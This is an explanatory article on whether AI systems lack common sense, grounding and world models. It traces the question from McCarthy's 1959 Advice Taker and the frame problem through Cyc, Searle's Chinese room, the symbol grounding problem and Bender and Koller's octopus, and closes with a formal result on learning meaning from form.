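# Common sense, grounding and world models in AI: the argument that systems lack them and the proposals to build them

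## What common sense, grounding, world models and theory of mind mean

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have wanted to give computers common sense since the late 1950s. Critics have argued for almost as long that the resulting systems lack it, since a program can write a fluent essay or play strong chess and still miss something a child could point out. Critics attribute this to different faults, and their terms are easy to confuse because a single small accident at home can involve all of them.

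A woman leaves a glass of water near the edge of the kitchen table and goes to answer the front door. While she is out of the room, the cat pushes the glass off. Anyone watching knows that glass is brittle and that the word "glass" refers to the object beside the cat. They can predict that the glass will fall and break and that the water will spill. They also know that the woman believes her water is still on the table and will come back expecting to drink it.

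A person or animal can have some of these abilities without the others. Someone could memorise a handbook on the properties of glass and still be unable to pick out a glass in a cluttered room. A dog may jump clear of the falling glass but have no word for it. A three-year-old who correctly predicts the fall may still expect the woman to come back and look on the floor.

### Common sense and grounding

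Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people, causes and purposes that nearly all adults share but rarely state, and the ability to apply that knowledge. The *Machine Common Sense* programme page from DARPA, the US military's research agency, divides the knowledge into intuitive physics (how objects behave), intuitive psychology (why people do things) and ordinary facts that an average adult knows.

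Common sense involves applying knowledge as well as having it. In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) define it as the ability to use everyday experience effectively to reach practical goals, and they complain that AI research has spent nearly all its effort on the knowledge. Being able to say whether a wheelbarrow weighs more than a grizzly bear is trivia. Someone who tells a friend to use a little common sense is asking the friend to let what they already know change what they do next. Brachman and Levesque add that people run on habit for most of the day, and that common sense comes into play when something breaks the routine. For example, a woman walks into her kitchen barefoot, sees water on the floor and stops because there might be broken glass. She has known for decades that broken glass cuts feet, but she uses common sense when she remembers it at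 the doorway, and a quiz of obvious facts would not measure whether she does.

A symbol, such as a word, is grounded if it is linked to the thing it stands for by more than other symbols. A dictionary links "glass" to words like "brittle" and "transparent", and links those to further words. A person who has held and dropped glasses also links the word to those objects. Philosophers have argued since 1980 that a system that receives only symbols can never acquire this second kind of link.

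*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes five senses of "grounding". Referential grounding links a word to what it picks out in the world, and the paper treats this as the sense at stake for AI. Sensorimotor grounding links a word to perception and movement, relational grounding to other words, communicative grounding to what two speakers have in common, and epistemic grounding to a store of knowledge. An engineer who calls a chatbot's answer "grounded" because it rests on retrieved documents means epistemic grounding, not referential grounding. The paper also distinguishes grounding from understanding, since a system's internal states could refer to real glasses without the system understanding anything about them.

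### World models

A world model is an internal representation of the state of some part of the world, with a way to predict how that state changes, usually in response to actions. The precise definition comes from control theory and from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes it as a loop. When the world is in state *s*, an agent, which may be a person, a robot or software, takes an action *a*. The world then moves to a new state *s′*, and the agent receives an observation, which usually shows only part of that state.

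A state is a set of facts about a situation that is enough to predict what can happen next. For the glass, these facts include its position, its speed and the hardness of the floor, but not its colour, which doesn't affect the fall. A photograph is an observation rather than a state, because it doesn't show whether a glass in mid-air is rising or falling.

The transition function does the predicting. Its usual notation is p(s′ | s, a): the probability that the next state is s′, given that the present state is s and the agent takes action a. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the glass stands two centimetres from the edge and the cat taps it. The function might give a probability of 0.8 to a glass now standing on the very rim and 0.2 to a glass in pieces on the floor. To look two steps ahead, the system applies the function again to every possible result and adds up:

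p(s″ | s, a, a′) = Σ p(s″ | s′, a′) · p(s′ | s, a), summed over all s′.

Suppose one tap breaks a glass with probability 0.2 and otherwise leaves it on the rim, where a second tap breaks it with probability 0.9. Two taps then break it with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. A robot could calculate this probability for each available action without touching the glass, then choose one. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) separates prediction from choice, calling the world model descriptive and the planner, which picks actions to reach a goal, normative. This distinction helps diagnose faults. A robot that breaks the glass may have mispredicted the fall, or it may have predicted the fall correctly while pursuing a goal that gave no weight to broken glasses.

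In most recent systems, a neural network learns to represent the state from examples, instead of people writing it by hand. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. It learns to compress its input into a latent state, a summary that no one observes directly and whose entries need not correspond to anything with a name.

The idea predates AI. The Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed it as a hypothesis about the brain in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He divided thinking into three steps: translating an outside process into symbols, reasoning from those symbols to others, and translating the result back into an expectation or an act. Machines of the day already did something similar. Kelvin's tide predictor combined the motions of pulleys on levers into a single curve that followed the height of the water at a given port.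 Craik's point was that a model need not look like the process it imitates, so long as its parts stand in the same relations as the parts of that process. An animal with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head can try out alternatives and respond to a danger before meeting it. Craik also recognized that any working model is an analogy and so must break down somewhere.

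As Quanta Magazine recounts, a late-1960s AI program called SHRDLU answered questions about toy blocks using a handcrafted world model of a tabletop, but models of that kind did not work in messier settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, declaring that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks that learn their own models later revived interest in world models.

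### Three things that go by the same name

The revival left the term "world model" without an agreed meaning. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no universally accepted definition, and *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) counts at least six kinds of system that are called world models. Most of the disputes involve three uses of the term.

In one sense, a world model is a predictor used for planning, the p(s′ | s, a) of the kitchen example. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company that aims to use video to teach machines how the physical world behaves, uses the term this way. ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) quotes him defining a world model as something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". Such a model does not have to generate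 images.

Other people use "world model" to mean a system that turns a prompt into video or into a space that a viewer can explore. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded, released one called Atlas on 12 November 2026, according to its *Research & Insights* page. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) separates renderers, which output pixels for human eyes, from simulators, which output geometry and physics that another program can compute with. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge*, Li gives the example of a new hospital wing, which a renderer can depict beautifully without capturing whether the structure is sound. The taxonomy also counts planners, which output actions, as world models, whereas *Agentic World Modeling* excludes them.

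The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus uses "world model" in yet another sense, to mean a structured record of entities. In his June 2025 essay *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, he asks for a "persistent, stable, updatable" representation of the things in some part of the world. A chess program keeps one when it stores which piece stands on which square and updates the entry after every move. An ant keeps one when it tracks its own position on the way out and then walks straight home. For the kitchen, the record would list a broken glass on the floor, a cat on the table and a woman at the front door.

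A system can have one of these without the others. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory notes in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that a model may infer the right compact state but render it badly, while a video generator may produce striking footage but lose track of whatever is out of view. The statement that language models have no world model could therefore be any of three claims, and evidence against one may not refute the others. For example, Marcus objects that nobody can locate where a language model stores its facts about a particular person. Showing that the model correctly predicts the result of a push would not answer that objection.

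Asking which questions a model can answer avoids some of the dispute over the term. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a scale that Jacob Andreas of MIT proposed, using the solar system as an example. A look-up table returns only stored answers. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, can show that, but not what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were heavier. A simulator built on gravity can work that out.

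### What a language model learns from

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. In the procedure Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words such as "-ing", and punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the network to make the token that actually came next more probable. The usual measure of error is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual token. If "broke" comes after "the cat pushed the glass off the table and it", a network that gave "broke" a probability of 0.3 has an error of about 1.2, and one that gave it 0.01 has an error of about 4.6. The first stage of training consists entirely of these small corrections,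 repeated over hundreds of billions of words. No one tells the network what a glass is, but words that occur in similar contexts, such as "glass" and "cup", end up with similar vectors.

Developers then train the model further with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass a check. This stage turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and works through problems.

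Early language models took only text as input, but most leading ones now also take images. *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models* (2026) describes a common design in which a separate network, the image encoder, converts a picture into vectors, and further training teaches the system to map between these and the language model's own vectors. The encoder may itself have learned from captioned pictures, by predicting whether a caption belongs to an image. A result about a text-only model from 2020 is therefore weak evidence about a 2026 model that has learned from photographs of glasses as well as sentences about them. Whether the photographs supply grounding is a separate question, and Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

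### Sally, Anne and the false belief

Knowing what the woman at the door believes requires theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and use these to predict their behaviour. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have this ability. They called it a theory because nobody can observe a belief directly, and because supposing that others have beliefs lets us predict what they will do.

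The usual test of theory of mind is a false-belief task, in which someone must predict what a person with a mistaken belief will do. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, adapted an earlier puppet play into the version that became standard. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look.

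The correct answer is that Sally will look in the basket, but a child who only reports where the marble is will say the box. Sally's belief has to be false for the test to work. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child with no notion of Sally's beliefs would answer correctly just by saying where the marble was. Children pass by about the age of four, according to Leslie's (1994) summary of the early studies. The 1985 paper used the task to argue that autistic children lack a theory of mind. The Transmitter's *Theory of mind in autism* traces the later difficulties with that claim, but the task has stayed in use.

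The kitchen example has the same structure as the doll story, except that the falling glass makes a noise. If the woman heard the crash, she no longer believes that her water is on the table, and the prediction changes. An observer therefore needs intuitive physics as well as psychology to predict correctly.

### The critics' claim and the opposing one

Researchers disagree about how much of this a language model acquires. In a 2022 survey that Mitchell cites, specialists in language processing split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Much of the disagreement is over heuristics, rules of thumb that give right answers in common cases without representing why they are right. Mitchell's example is a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The malignant lesions in its training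 photographs more often had a ruler beside them, and the network became more likely to classify a lesion as malignant when the photograph included a ruler.

The critics hold that language models are very large versions of this network. On their account, text leaves out most of common sense, because people seldom write down what everybody knows, and the common sense it does contain is disconnected from the things it describes. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that humans supply whatever grounding a model's words have. Training gives the model a large stock of heuristics, which pass for understanding wherever the training text was plentiful. In unfamiliar situations the heuristics fail, and the model makes mistakes that no person would make. Marcus writes that such systems do everything "through mimicry", considers their lack of a world model arguably more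 fundamental than their failures at reasoning, and warns that relying on them puts lives at risk. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, whom Mitchell quotes, assert that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long the training lasts.

Their opponents, starting from the same training procedure, argue that because people wrote the text about a world, the best way to predict it across every subject is to represent that world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls text "a projection of the world" in a passage that Mitchell quotes, and says that the network learns a compressed and usable representation of what lies behind it. Zhu points out that text is full of actions and their consequences, so a network that learns to continue "she pushed the glass off the table" gets practice at a transition function. *The Representational Alignment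 Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that "mountain" and "trail" occur together in sentences because mountains and trails occur together in the world, and that grounding requires only the right patterns, caused in the right way. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on human feedback can give even a text-only model the necessary causal ties to the world. On this view, the silly mistakes do not prove that a system lacks a world model, because people's own world models are rough too. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* describes them as messy habits of thought that approximate the formal ideal when they work well. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick considers the objections premature until researchers have established what the models' internal representations are.

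## From 1959: common sense written down as logic

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, made the first detailed plan for giving a computer common sense. He presented it in 1958 and published it in 1959 as "Programs with Common Sense". The paper proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which would store its knowledge as sentences of formal logic so that a user could improve the program by telling it something new instead of rewriting it. McCarthy defined a program as having common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it knows and what people tell it.

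### From the desk to the airport

In McCarthy's example, a man is sitting at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The program starts with these facts:

at(I, desk), at(desk, home), at(car, home), at(home, county), at(airport, county), walkable(home), drivable(county)

One rule is that if the desk is at home and home is in the county, then the desk is in the county. Two others cover travel. Within a walkable place, the man can walk from wherever he is to any other spot. Within a drivable place, he can drive from one spot to another if the car is at the first spot and he is at the car. A fourth rule is that once he has gone somewhere, he is there.

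The program can derive a plan from these. Home is walkable and contains both the desk and the car, so the man can walk to the car. The county is drivable and contains both home and the airport, so once he is at the car he can drive to the airport. Another rule joins the two steps into one plan, and under a last rule the program carries out the first step of any plan that ends in something the man wants. The output is do(go(desk, car, walking)). The plan depends on where the car is, as does the answer to the car wash question that language models got wrong decades later.

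The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was in the audience and called the idea half-baked. According to the published *Discussion of the Paper*, he asked whether a taxi might not be cheaper, and pointed out that the example never mentioned time. His main objection was that a machine with millions of facts in memory would still have to pick out the few it needed. He did not think any program could divide all the facts in the universe into those that matter to a given problem and those that don't. McCarthy answered that the example was meant to show the kinds of reasoning involved, and that the conceptual difficulties already arose in a problem this small. He expected that adding complexity would be easy once researchers had solved them.

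### What an action leaves alone

McCarthy was right that small examples were hard enough. In the 1959 notation, at(car, home) is true without reference to time, so it stays true after the man has driven the car to the airport. During the 1960s McCarthy fixed this with the situation calculus, which labels each changeable fact with the situation in which it holds. The term do(a, s) denotes the situation that results from doing action *a* in situation *s*.

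The repair exposed a new problem. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) tried to prove that a person who looks up a friend's number and dials it will end up talking to the friend. The proof failed because their axioms did not include the facts that someone who has a telephone still has it after opening the phone book and that the friend is still at home. They had to add both by hand. They used the term "frame problem" for this need to state what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Researchers call the extra statements frame axioms. One for the kitchen would be that if the glass is on the table, it is still there after the woman opens the front door.

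McCarthy and Hayes calculated that *n* actions and *m* changeable facts might need *mn* such statements. A household robot with 100 actions and 500 facts could therefore need up to 50,000 of them, nearly all as trivial as the one about the door. Brachman and Levesque's lecture slides (*KR & R*, 2005) double the figure, because a fact that stays true and a fact that stays false need separate axioms. Their examples of events that do not change an object's colour include using the phone and electing a new Prime Minister of Canada.

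McCarthy and Hayes saw a second difficulty in the same phone call. The phone book page might be missing, the caller might be blind, or the phone system might be out of order. The rule could list each exception, but someone could always think of another.

### Assuming that nothing changes

People seem to assume that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Classical logic cannot express this assumption, because exceptions must be able to overturn conclusions drawn from it, and adding a sentence to a classical theory never removes a conclusion. Around 1980 several researchers devised logics that let a program draw a conclusion and retract it later. In McCarthy's version, every fact stays true after every event unless it is "abnormal" with respect to that event, and the program considers only interpretations of its axioms with no unnecessary abnormality.

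Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this on a short story with an obvious right answer. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at a man who is alive at the start. Under the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, and a shot from a loaded gun kills. No axiom gives waiting any effect, so the gun should stay loaded and the man should die.

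In the intended interpretation, the only abnormality is that the man dies when the gun is fired. But Hanks and McDermott found another interpretation with only one abnormality, in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, so the shot does nothing and the man lives. Neither interpretation has an unnecessary abnormality, so the logic provides no basis for choosing between them. It follows only that the man ends up either alive or dead. The result became known as the Yale shooting problem, after Hanks and McDermott's university.

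Preferring whichever interpretation puts the abnormality later gives the right answer here. Hanks and McDermott objected that the conclusion then came from this preference, and the logic was only a way of writing it down. The preference could also give the wrong answer, because if several years passed between loading and firing, one might reasonably doubt that the gun was still loaded.

The logician Raymond Reiter found a way in 1991 to avoid default reasoning for many problems. He grouped the axioms by fact instead of by action. For each fact, a successor-state axiom lists everything that can make it true and everything that can make it false:

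Broken(x, do(a, s)) ↔ [*a* is dropping x, and x is fragile] or [Broken(x, s), and *a* is not repairing x]

After any action, then, an object is broken if the action was dropping it and it is fragile, or if it was already broken and the action did not repair it. Opening the front door is neither a drop nor a repair, so the axiom implies that an intact glass stays intact, without anyone having to write that down. The robot with 500 facts now needs about 500 successor-state axioms instead of 50,000 frame axioms, plus 100 more to define when each action is possible. However, the author must know every way in which a fact can change, and the axiom above fails if, for example, a cat can push a glass off a table.

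Default reasoning recovered too. Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* recounts that Reiter had proposed a simpler default in 1980: if a fact holds before an action, and nothing contradicts its holding afterwards, conclude that it does. The Yale paper had not tested that rule. Reiter's default works well once programmers write the effects of actions as one-way rules, because a program can then no longer reason backwards from the man's survival to the gun having been empty. By 2001 the default was part of a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts of its control system had failed. The program needed defaults because flipping one switch had a string of indirect effects, which successor-state axioms do not handle easily.

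The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* judges the technical problem "more-or-less solved", but Bar-Hillel's question about relevance remains. When a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard, it must update the position of the cup, and of a spoon if one is in the cup, but not the date or the room temperature. Checking every fact after every movement would take far too long, so the robot needs to know in advance which facts could matter. That depends on its task, such as making tea or cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for recognizing the context would need a wider context of their own, and so on without end. One reply is that people also overlook spoons, so a robot could be allowed rough rules of thumb. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that someone still has to say where a robot using those rules should stop looking.

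### Naive physics, and why a physics engine could not replace it

Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's co-author, thought researchers were spending too long on toy problems. In "The Naive Physics Manifesto", written in the late 1970s, he urged them to write down in logic a large part of what ordinary people know about the physical world, and only later write the programs that would use it. His own main attempt covered liquids, which are awkward because they have no fixed shape and merge when they meet. Hayes described the world in terms of "histories", pieces of space with a beginning and an end in time, such as the spreading of a puddle. Histories that never touch cannot affect each other, so a description of a puddle spreading in the kitchen needs no axiom about the front door.

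A few researchers joined in, but they formalized only fragments of common sense. In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), Drew McDermott, who had been one of them, blamed the slow progress on the premise that most everyday reasoning is deduction, or close to it.

A physics engine seems to avoid the need to write all these axioms. It is a program, used in video games, that calculates the movement of objects in small time steps. It needs no axiom that a glass pushed off a table falls, because its calculations produce the fall. Some psychologists have proposed that people judge whether a tower of blocks will topple by running a similar simulation in their heads.

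Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus answered in "The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning" (2016) that simulation works best under four conditions. The task must be prediction, the information must be complete, a reasonably good theory must be available, and the range of sizes and times must not be extreme. A falling glass in a video game meets all of them. Ordinary questions about a kitchen often don't:

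- Someone who finds water on the floor wants to know how it got there, which is not a prediction.
- A person who hears that there is water in a sealed bottle inside a bag knows that it will go wherever the bag goes. An engine cannot start until it has a shape and a weight for the bottle.
- A good theory exists for rigid objects, but it is much harder to find one for a sponge or a torn paper bag.
- The glass shatters in milliseconds, and the puddle takes hours to dry.

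Running the simulation many times with different guesses can make up for some missing information. But it is a strange way to learn that water stays in a closed bottle, and no number of runs would prove this for bottles of every shape. Davis and Marcus concluded that simulation could be one tool among several, but that a machine would still need general knowledge of the kind Hayes wanted to write down.

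### Cyc

The largest attempt to write it down began in 1984, when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc, from "encyclopedia". His staff examined pieces of text for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give the example of a horse that someone led into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" means the horse's, because horses have heads and barns do not. An employee would make that as general as possible ("animals have heads"), then write it in Cyc's logical language. Written in ordinary logical notation, the rule that people love their children is:

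(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc combines logical rules such as "for every x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y." In their example, Cyc is given the fact that a person is watching their daughter take her first step, and has to determine whether the person is smiling. It assumes that the person is not and looks for a contradiction. According to its rules, a daughter is one's child, people love their children, a first step is an accomplishment, an accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy, and happy people smile. This contradicts the assumption, so Cyc concludes that the person is smiling, and the chain of rules also serves as an explanation.

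Cyc's logic is sound, but its rules are only usually true, so long arguments become unreliable. If each step of a hundred-step argument held 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole argument would hold only about 37% of the time. Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against a conclusion and gives priority to the more specific ones. For example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but if most people in Vitoria speak Basque and Fred lives in Vitoria, Cyc concludes that Fred speaks Basque. Cyc also divides its rules among some 10,000 contexts, so that Jedi can exist in the Star Wars context but not in the real-world one.

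Good general rules greatly reduced the number of statements Cyc's staff had to write. Recording individually that no moose is a mouse, and so on for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take about a hundred million statements. The staff instead used biologists' classification of species and the rule that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. Even so, the collection grew from about a million assertions in 1994 to about 24.5 million in 2017, and took some 2,000 person-years.

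Cyc did have practical uses. The search company Lycos used it to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous search terms, and the Cleveland Clinic used it to answer researchers' questions about heart surgery. In another project with the clinic, Cyc searched for chains of biological causes that could explain statistical links between mutations and diseases. One chain led in about ten steps from a mutation to early osteoporosis, and predicted a raised level of vitamin D that researchers could look for in the patient records. These were specialist uses, and they did not lead to general common sense.

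Lenat and Marcus admit some of the reasons. Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough, it understood English much less well than a chatbot does, and it was often too slow. Its language could express almost anything that English can, which made general-purpose reasoning hopelessly slow, so the staff added more than 1,100 specialized reasoners, including one just for quadratic equations. The general theorem prover remained as a last resort until Lenat's team noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and run out of time. Switching it off had no effect except that Cyc sometimes ran faster. Cyc also did not fulfill McCarthy's hope that a program could take advice from anyone, because its advice had to come from trained staff, who sometimes had to write a new reasoner to go with it.

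The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos has called Cyc a "catastrophic failure" because its need for hand-fed knowledge never ended. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes its reception outside the company as lukewarm and suggests that this may be because the system is closed. Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc can answer trillions of trillions of common-sense questions almost instantly on a laptop, but secrecy weakens the case for it because outsiders have had little chance to test how often it correctly answers questions its staff had not anticipated.

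Cyc's defenders think it has abilities that language models lack. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus asked ChatGPT whether Romeo dies during *Romeo and Juliet*, just after it had told them that he commits suicide at the end, and it replied that there was no way to know. It also answered wrongly when asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. They argue that Cyc can deduce such facts from general rules, even though almost nobody writes the facts down. A few wrong answers from a 2023 chatbot are weak evidence about its successors. Their stronger point is that Cyc can trace every conclusion back to the rules and facts behind it, which matters to a doctor deciding whether to act on one.

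They therefore proposed combining the two. Cyc could check a language model's statements, explain them, and draw further conclusions from them. It could also generate millions of obvious truths for the model to train on. The language model could translate English into Cyc's logic, taking over the slowest part of the staff's work. When they asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the result looked right at first glance but made the date the thing that touched the object. Lenat and Marcus thought even this might save time, since Cyc could start from the garbled version and correct it. They reported no test of a combined system. Researchers who have since paired language models with symbolic rules have mostly had the models write the rules themselves.

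## From 1980: the argument that words alone carry no meaning

Cyc's symbol for a cat led only to other symbols, and nothing in the machine connected any of them with an animal. Lenat's staff could not have answered this objection by adding more rules about cats. Philosophers first raised it against programs that worked with hand-written symbols, but it applies just as naturally to language models, which take in and produce words.

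### The Chinese room and the Chinese dictionary

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the Berkeley philosopher John Searle argued that running a computer program is never enough by itself to produce intentionality. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a thought can be about a glass of water.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and Chinese writing looks to him like "meaningless squiggles". People outside pass him sheets of it, along with rules in English for matching one set of shapes with another and handing certain shapes back. He does not know that the sheets he receives contain questions and the ones he returns contain answers. With good enough rules, his answers would pass for a native speaker's, yet he would not understand a word of them. In a later summary, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*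 quotes, he compares the boxes of Chinese symbols to a database and the book of rules to the program. A computer running the program does nothing that the man does not do, so it does not understand Chinese either.

Searle's immediate target was a group of programs by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about short stories. But he wrote that the same argument applied to SHRDLU, the blocks program, and any other computer simulation of the mind.

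Some critics replied that the whole room understands Chinese, even though the man, who is only one part of it, does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and leave the room, and would then be the whole system but still not understand Chinese. This answer is less decisive than it sounds, because nobody could memorise rules good enough for fluent conversation, and our intuitions about a person who had done so may be unreliable. Other critics proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle thought this would only send more symbols into the room, since the man would not know that some of them came from a camera. He held that a machine needs causal powers equal to the brain's in order to understand, and that better sensors do not supply them.

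In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a narrower problem, which he thought engineers could solve. As Coelho Mollo and Millière recount, he set aside the question of understanding and asked how a machine's symbols could mean anything except to the people who read them. He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters leads only to other strings, so the learner never reaches a thing that a word stands for.

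Harnad's solution was to tie the most basic symbols to two kinds of sensory representation. One kind copies the pattern that an object makes on the senses, and the other records the features that distinguish, say, horses from other animals. Neural networks could learn both. Once "horse" and "stripes" are tied to these representations, a learner can pick up "zebra" from a verbal description. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that a mental picture of a horse is another representation, so someone still has to explain what connects it to horses.

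### The octopus

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models in 2020, in a paper called "Climbing towards NLU". By "form" they meant the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They defined meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is the communicative intent behind it, which is what the speaker wants to achieve. Someone who calls "there's glass on the floor" to a barefoot woman intends her to stop. She understands the sentence if she gets from the words to that intent. The argument then runs:

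1. A language model learns from form alone.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Nobody can learn a relation by looking at only one side of it.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands. They find telegraphs joined by an underwater cable and start to chat. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting which signals follow which. One day it cuts the cable and begins answering A in B's place.

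The octopus handles small talk well. When A reports that she has built a catapult for coconuts, it can reply with the sort of thing B used to say about her other inventions. Then a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus does not know what a stick or a bear is, so it cannot work out how someone could use a stick against a bear. Bender and Koller thought that if A survived, she would discover the deception at this point.

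Besides making a claim about meaning, the story predicts that A will eventually catch the octopus, and that prediction has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that by 2023 language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. In their version of the story, A therefore never catches the octopus, which leaves only the intuition that its signals would still mean nothing.

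Mistakes are poor evidence for that intuition. In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice. The model continued, "drink it. You are now dead." They concluded that GPT-3 had no idea what grape juice was or what it meant to be dead. The answer shows that the 2020 model was unreliable on the subject, but a person who wrongly thought grape juice was poisonous would still be talking about grape juice.

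Bender and Koller's definition of meaning can also be challenged. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) relates it to an older distinction between what a speaker means on some occasion and what a sentence means in the language. "The glass is on the table" means the same thing in English whether a person says it or a machine prints it. A model with no intentions would have no speaker's meaning to convey, but it might still learn what sentences mean.

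Specialists did not settle the matter. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues thought that scepticism about future models "may be premature", though they did not consider it obvious that such models could ever understand anything. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues reported the near-even split that Mitchell cites. They ran their survey in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to current opinion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it to describe the division.

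### A proof about hidden numbers

In Bender and Koller's second example, a system learns a programming language by reading code, without ever seeing what the code does when it runs. One reply was that programmers put tests in their code. A line such as "x = 3; assert x == 3" states that two expressions have the same value, and programmers mostly write assertions that hold. Ordinary text contains similar statements, as when a writer says truthfully that this cat is the cat Mary owns. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked whether a perfect learner could get all of a language's meaning from such hints.

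They write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of an expression *e* in a context κ, which is the text on either side of it. In place of a heap of code, the learner gets an oracle that it can ask about any two expressions in any context:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

The learner's program μ can question the oracle a finite number of times before it produces a representation μ(e) of each expression. A second program, δ, sees only the representations and the context. The learner has captured the language if δ can always tell whether two expressions have the same value:

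⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ exactly when δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) = 1.

The first theorem shows that the learner can always succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, queries the oracle to check whether each one equals the expression, and stops at the first that does. For both "2+6" and "4+4" that string is "8", so they get the same representation, and δ only has to check whether two representations match.

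The second theorem concerns languages in which an expression's value can change. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of such languages in which each program contains a function leq() that returns True if *n* is less than *M*. The number *n* is visible and differs from program to program. *M* is the same throughout a language and may be infinite, but the learner does not know it. The learner has to represent leq() and True well enough to tell when they are equal.

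Suppose *M* is infinite, so that they are always equal. The learner tries finitely many values of *n*, the largest being 1,000, and the oracle answers "equal" every time. It would have given the same answers if *M* were 1,001, so the learner ends up with the same representations in both cases. But when *n* is 5,000, leq() is True in the first language and False in the second, so the learner is wrong about one of them. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the same problem arises with a larger finite *M*.

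The proof holds only if the learner must be right in every context and there is no limit on how large *n* can get. With a limit, the difficulty almost disappears. If *n* never exceeds a million, the learner can find everything it needs to know about *M* in about 20 questions by halving the range each time. The proof also treats values as depending only on the surrounding text, whereas the truth of "the glass is on the table" depends on where the glass is. Merrill and colleagues expect this to make English harder than code, but state that they "do not prove anything about natural languages".

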